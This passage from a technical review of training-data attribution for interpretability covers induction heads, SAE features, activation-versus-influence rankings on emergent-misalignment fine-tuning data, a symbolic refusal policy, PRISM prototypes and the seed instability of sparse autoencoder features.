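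MDA estimates only the direct effect of data on a unit's own weights. An induction head relies on earlier heads, so data could also affect it by changing those heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 after an intervention while other heads became stronger, which suggests that they partly compensated.

There is much less evidence for sparse features. In Pythia-70M, the influential samples for SAE feature 9500 contained LaTeX formulas, and those for feature 31939 had many line breaks. Chen and colleagues present these as qualitative examples and did not test them by retraining. It is also unclear what influence on an SAE feature would mean. Their framework assigns each feature its encoder and decoder weights, but these weights belong to the SAE, and the language model's training never changed them.

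Chen and colleagues compared influential samples with random and matched ones, but not with the samples that activate a unit most. The influential and most activating samples might overlap considerably. A LaTeX feature would presumably fire on formulas whether or not those particular formulas had helped form it.

### Ranking training data by activation and by influence

The closest comparison comes from fine-tuning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set $\phi$ to the activation along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ and showed how a ranking by activation follows from the influence formula through a series of simplifications:

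1. Replace the Hessian, and then the matrix that links the effects of training on one text to activity on another, with the identity matrix. The score now depends only on $\mathbf{v}$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activity.
2. Approximate that gradient by the difference between the model's activity on the training answer, $\mathbf{a}_{\text{train}}$, and on the answer it would have written itself, $\mathbf{a}_{\text{own}}$. The score becomes $\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{a}_{\text{train}}-\mathbf{a}_{\text{own}})$.
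3. Drop the model's own answer, which leaves $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_{\text{train}}$, the activation itself.

The last step discards useful information. If a training answer has an activation of 30 along $\mathbf{v}$ and the model's own answer would have had 29, training on it should change little, but ranking by activation would still put it near the top.

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Half of each dataset was harmless, and half contained bad medical advice, extreme opinions, insecure code or wrong solutions to maths problems. The direction $\mathbf{v}$ represented a trait such as "evil". They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, fine-tuned the model again and measured the trait.

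In Qwen2.5-7B, ranking by activation worked well for the evil trait on the medical and opinion data, but sometimes failed completely on the maths data. Wrong arithmetic has no obviously evil content, so it presumably activates the direction weakly even when training on it makes the model more evil. Scoring influence on the direction worked best on all four datasets. It took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, while ranking by activation took 57.

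Activation can still be the better choice in practice. Kowal and colleagues used it to select 5% of the examples in a real collection of assistant conversations, choosing those that seemed least likely to increase the evil trait. Fine-tuning on these examples gave an evil score of 0.8, compared with about 2.3 for the whole dataset, and the same capability score of 67. Most of these tests used directions for whole traits, so they do not show how well activation would identify the data that caused a sparse feature to form.

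### Attribution to a policy built from features

A training example can also change how a model uses a feature that already exists. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied this for refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fitted a linear model, which they call a symbolic policy, that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 SAE features. Its weights are

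$$\mathbf{W} = (\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{Y},$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ holds the feature activations on a set of prompts, $\mathbf{Y}$ the log-probabilities, and $\lambda$ limits the size of the weights. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they took one training step and estimated the change in $\mathbf{W}$. One part comes from changes in the feature activations and the other from changes in the refusal probabilities.

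One training example paired the request "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" with a refusal. Training on it moved the weight of a feature for violent scenes towards refusal by 0.298, as expected. It also moved the weight of a feature for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups by 0.532, although the request mentions no such group. Someone who looked only at the features that the request activates could easily miss this effect.

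These scores describe the linear model, which roughly approximates the language model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the linear model predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing examples that people judged to have misplaced effects raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 79.5% to 84.0%, but the model had scored 85.0% before fine-tuning. Habibi and colleagues ran this experiment with one seed and did not compare it with removing random examples. The dictionary stayed fixed throughout, so the study cannot show how a new feature forms.

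### Models built around retrievable examples

Ley and colleagues propose building the connection to training data into the model itself. Their architecture, PRISM, replaces the last step of a language model with a sparse sum of learned vectors called prototypes. If $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the model's final vector at token $t$, $\mathbf{p}_i$ a prototype and $a_{t,i}$ its activation, the scores for the next token are

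$$\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{z}_t = \mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{r}_t + \sum_i a_{t,i}\,\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{p}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{W}_U$ turns vectors into logits and $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the part of $\mathbf{z}_t$ that the prototypes do not explain.

The main difference from a sparse autoencoder is an extra training objective that, in every batch, pulls each prototype towards its most similar token vector and each token vector towards its most similar prototype. In a small model trained on children's stories, the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest token vector was 0.987 with this objective and 0.179 without it. Adding the objective hardly changed the loss on new text. When prototypes were added to a finished model instead, the similarity was at most 0.473.

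There is better reason to think that PRISM's retrieved examples shaped a prototype than that an SAE's top-activating sequences shaped a feature, because PRISM's training explicitly pulls prototypes towards texts like the retrieved ones. But Ley and colleagues measured the similarity of 0.987 on validation text, which the model had not trained on, so a text can lie very close to a prototype without having influenced it.

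Ley and colleagues calculate influence only through the prototypes, and they do most of the calculation in advance and store it. This made queries 470 times faster than with EK-FAC on the story model. The rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, and the overlap grew when the calculation included the Hessian, so shared prototype activation does not explain all of the agreement. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that the scores apply to a fixed model, and that retraining without some of the data could also change the layers that determine which prototypes are active.

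### The dictionary's own data and seed

A sparse feature's direction also depends on how researchers trained the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same eight billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors and the two decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

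Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the others. Larger dictionaries shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on activation size were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

Features without a match in another SAE can still have good labels. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Both SAEs had trained on the same court citations, so those texts alone cannot explain why only one SAE has this feature.

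In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used many more seeds, training 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Their labels more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

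Together, the unstable features covered similar regions of the model's activity in every run, so they were not simply noise. Suppose such a region has four dimensions. One SAE could learn the four axes, and another could learn four perpendicular directions with entries of $\pm\tfrac12$. Every cosine between the two sets is $\pm0.5$, so no features match, although both sets cover the same region. In such a case, the seed determines only how the dictionary divides the region into features, because the region itself comes from the model's activity.

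To test whether the retrieved sequences caused a feature to form, researchers could retrain the model without the feature's top-activating sequences and train a new dictionary on it. If the new dictionary has no matching feature, the removal may not be the reason, because a feature that normally appears in 75% of dictionary runs would be missing a quarter of the time anyway. Stable features suit the test better, since a feature that appears in 95% of runs would be missing from two independent dictionaries by chance in only 1 of 400 tests. The test also needs a control model retrained with the same number of randomly chosen sequences removed, because retraining alone can change the directions a model uses to represent things.
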